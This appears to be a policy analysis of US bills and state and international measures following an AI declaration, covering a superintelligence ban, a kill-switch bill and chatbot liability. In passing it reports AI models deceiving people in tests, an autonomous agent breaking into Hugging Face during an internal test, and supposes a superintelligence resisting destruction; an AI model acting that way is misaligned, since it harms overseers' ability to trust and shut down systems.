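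The definition may have become narrower before publication. Sanders and Casar's September summary of the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. That wording would make AI that only equalled people illegal. OpenAI had released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Reporters describe the final text as covering only systems that exceed humans, though they may have simplified it.

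The pause is more clearly defined. According to Stan, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took slightly more than that. The bill would therefore stop work on roughly the same class of systems as the pause FLI proposed in its 2023 letter, although FLI asked for only six months and Sanders and Casar set no end date.

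Their pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This would give the president a lot of control over how long it lasted. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted faster development could shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. The Declaration calls for an independent body, but a cabinet department would not be very independent because the president can dismiss its head.

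After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan described self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because AI models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict ban on systems able to deceive could cover products that millions of people use.

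The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system able to disempower humanity might stop officials from destroying it. Rules about earlier systems are more likely to work, which is a good reason to act on warning signs.

Companies that broke the law would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", which normally means a government dissolves the company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Declaration's criminal penalties would apply only to executives, but under the bill an engineer could go to prison for helping to train a model that had harmed nobody.

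### Who supported the ban

The bill divided the Declaration's supporters. Brendan Steinhauser's group, the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the Declaration, including its proposed ban on superintelligence. When Sanders and Casar published a bill to impose a ban, Steinhauser did not endorse it. He told Roll Call that they deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

He may have objected to the pause or the prison terms rather than the ban itself, but his answer still supports Dean Ball's argument that people agree on statements like these because the unpleasant details are missing.

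Some AI company employees went further than Steinhauser. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, named two supporters of the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. No one on the Declaration's spring list of endorsers had listed OpenAI as an employer. Employees may have felt that a bill that could affect their work was more worth the risk of speaking publicly, and the security incidents in the intervening months may also have changed some minds.

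The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the bill the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Free-market think tanks had apparently ignored the Declaration, so they seem to pay more attention when a proposal could become law.

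Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. That answers Castro only if smaller or more specialised systems can deliver those breakthroughs. If medical research needs the largest general models, the pause would delay it, and the sponsors would have to argue that the added safety justified the delay.

Casar also said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the United States to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

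### The emergency speech and the next Congress

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it.

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His statement had no legal effect, because only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders was asking Congress for an ordinary law, but no vote followed. His main proposals were the two already in the bill, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

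Sanders argued mostly for precaution. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as saying that the experts' fears might be misplaced but "I would rather be safe than sorry". Sanders also said that states would shut down a restaurant whose food made its customers sick, while Congress lets companies develop AI without basic safeguards.

The comparison is useful but incomplete, because inspectors know what food poisoning is and can trace its source, whereas the danger of superintelligence is a prediction about something that does not yet exist. Sanders's case depends on the view that some possible harms are large enough to justify acting before they occur.

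Sanders relied on individual experts for evidence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), an account of his prepared remarks, lists Hinton and Bengio, company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and a statement by more than 1,000 scientists. It does not mention the Declaration. Sanders had already appeared at an FLI event built around the Declaration, so the remarks were a natural place to cite it if he thought it would persuade senators.

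The Democratic majority will help Sanders in January, but probably not enough to pass his bill. Gioino expects him to return as chairman of the Senate health, education and labour committee, where he can call hearings. The Commerce Committee would still handle the bill if the Senate referred it there again, and opponents could require 60 votes to end debate.

Trump would then have to sign it. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that he promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, including many Republican votes.

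Warren's support for a pause, which Stan reported in September, may help among Democrats. Sanders also demands a pause, but FLI's Declaration does not include one, so her position is closer to his bill.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has better prospects. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

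Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules. Companies would then have 15 days to report a serious incident. After consulting other officials, the department could order them to slow down or shut down the system. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

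The requirement resembles the Declaration's principle on off-switches, but the bill's details more closely resemble earlier Californian legislation. The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at cloud computing prices and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 used the same training-cost threshold and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The frontier AI law that Newsom signed in September 2025 has a $500 million revenue threshold, though it counts the whole company's revenue, and a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents.

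Three matching numbers are better evidence of borrowing than a shared general idea such as a kill switch. Lieu, who represents a district in Los Angeles County, would have known about both California measures.

He also had an immediate reason to act, because OpenAI had disclosed two days before he and Moran introduced the bill that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Yet the bill might not have applied to that breach, because it covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model.

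The bill would also let a federal department order operators to shut down a powerful system, a power the Declaration does not mention. The Declaration calls for human operators to be able to shut such systems down themselves. Some of the coalition's conservatives might worry about the new power, because the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over a contract dispute and could be tempted to use a shutdown order for political reasons. The bill does limit these orders to serious incidents.

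The Alliance for Secure AI supports the Kill Switch Act, according to Giella, so at least one of the Declaration's endorsers is campaigning for a measure close to one of its principles. The Declaration may have helped groups like the Alliance present their demands as part of a wider movement, but Steinhauser was working on AI safety before he signed it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chairman of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He wanted the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ended. If it doesn't, he will be in a good position to reintroduce it in January.

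### Who should regulate, Washington or the states

The dispute over federal preemption, the use of federal rules to override state ones, was well under way before the Declaration. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, who later spoke at FLI's Washington assembly, led the effort with a Democratic colleague. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lieu's office replied that only Congress could create a national framework that overrode state laws.

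The main bill on the subject in late 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have preempted state rules for three years.

The argument is largely about whether states such as California could require more of developers than Congress does. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu would reject federal rules that prevented this, and that Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the revised text by the end of the month.

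The Declaration does not settle whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Its closest principle rules out regulatory exemptions for AI companies, but supporters of preemption would say that a company under one strong federal law is not exempt. This vagueness may have helped the coalition, because a conservative who wants states to decide and a progressive who wants a national regulator could both sign. It also means neither side in Congress can cite the Declaration to support its position.

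### Children's chatbots and liability

Congress was also working on the Declaration's most popular subjects before its release. In December 2025 the Republican senator Katie Britt said companies should be criminally liable if their chatbots had sexual relationships with children or encouraged suicide. Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’* quotes her demand that chatbots tell users they are machines and are not physicians or psychiatrists.

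Three months later, the Declaration made almost the same demands about disclosure, posing as a professional and criminal liability.

Britt's demands were already in the GUARD Act, which she and several other senators introduced in October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies. A month earlier, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers over defective products, much as the Declaration proposes.

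These bills make it difficult to credit the Declaration with later bills on the same subjects. A later bill with criminal penalties for individual executives would be better evidence of its influence, because the GUARD Act's penalties are for companies. But older proposals may also have included such penalties, so they would need checking first.

In September, Cappelletti wrote that Congress had so far done little to rein in the AI industry. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills, recorded in August that the Senate had passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible. The bill passed the Senate on 13 January, before the New Orleans meeting.

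### Florida and the other states

Florida's connection with FLI is more direct than that of any bill in Congress. On 9 March, five days after the Declaration's release, the state announced a partnership with FLI. A state government and a nonprofit would normally need more than five days to arrange a partnership, so this one probably did not result from the Declaration. More likely, both grew from FLI's existing contacts.

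Florida Governor Ron DeSantis had also proposed an AI bill of rights before the declaration, in December 2025. It would give parents controls over their children's use of chatbots and require that consumers be told when they are talking to an AI.

Other states had passed laws on several of the same subjects before the coalition met:

- **Companion chatbots:** California passed a law in 2025 that requires operators to say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.
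- **Labelling:** California's AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed in 2024, requires large providers to build a hidden mark into the images, video and audio that their systems generate.
- **Legal personhood:** Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had all ruled it out for AI by 2024.

California's labelling law predates the Declaration, though its start date could easily suggest otherwise. The legislature had postponed the start to August 2026, five months after the Declaration, but lawmakers had written the requirements two years earlier. The law places its main duty on AI companies rather than on the people who use their systems, which avoids some of the free-speech problems with the Declaration's labelling principle.

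State legislators who wanted to write a similar law in 2026 could copy these statutes, which already contained definitions, deadlines and penalties. This made the statutes much more useful as models than a principle of one or two sentences. The Declaration could still help legislators by showing them that conservatives and progressives support the idea.

### Two international appeals

Two later texts made similar demands outside the United States. Pope Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, in May, and heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September. Their broad themes also had sources older than the Declaration.

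The Vatican had published a long document on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence and states that people remain morally responsible for its use. A pope writing about human dignity and AI could draw on it, and the Declaration's general language about dignity, family and faith is too common in Catholic teaching for shared wording to identify a source.

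The call by heads of state for human control of the most advanced models also had a precedent. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The later call follows naturally from the earlier one, so only a citation, a distinctive phrase or a shared drafter would be good evidence that the Declaration influenced it.
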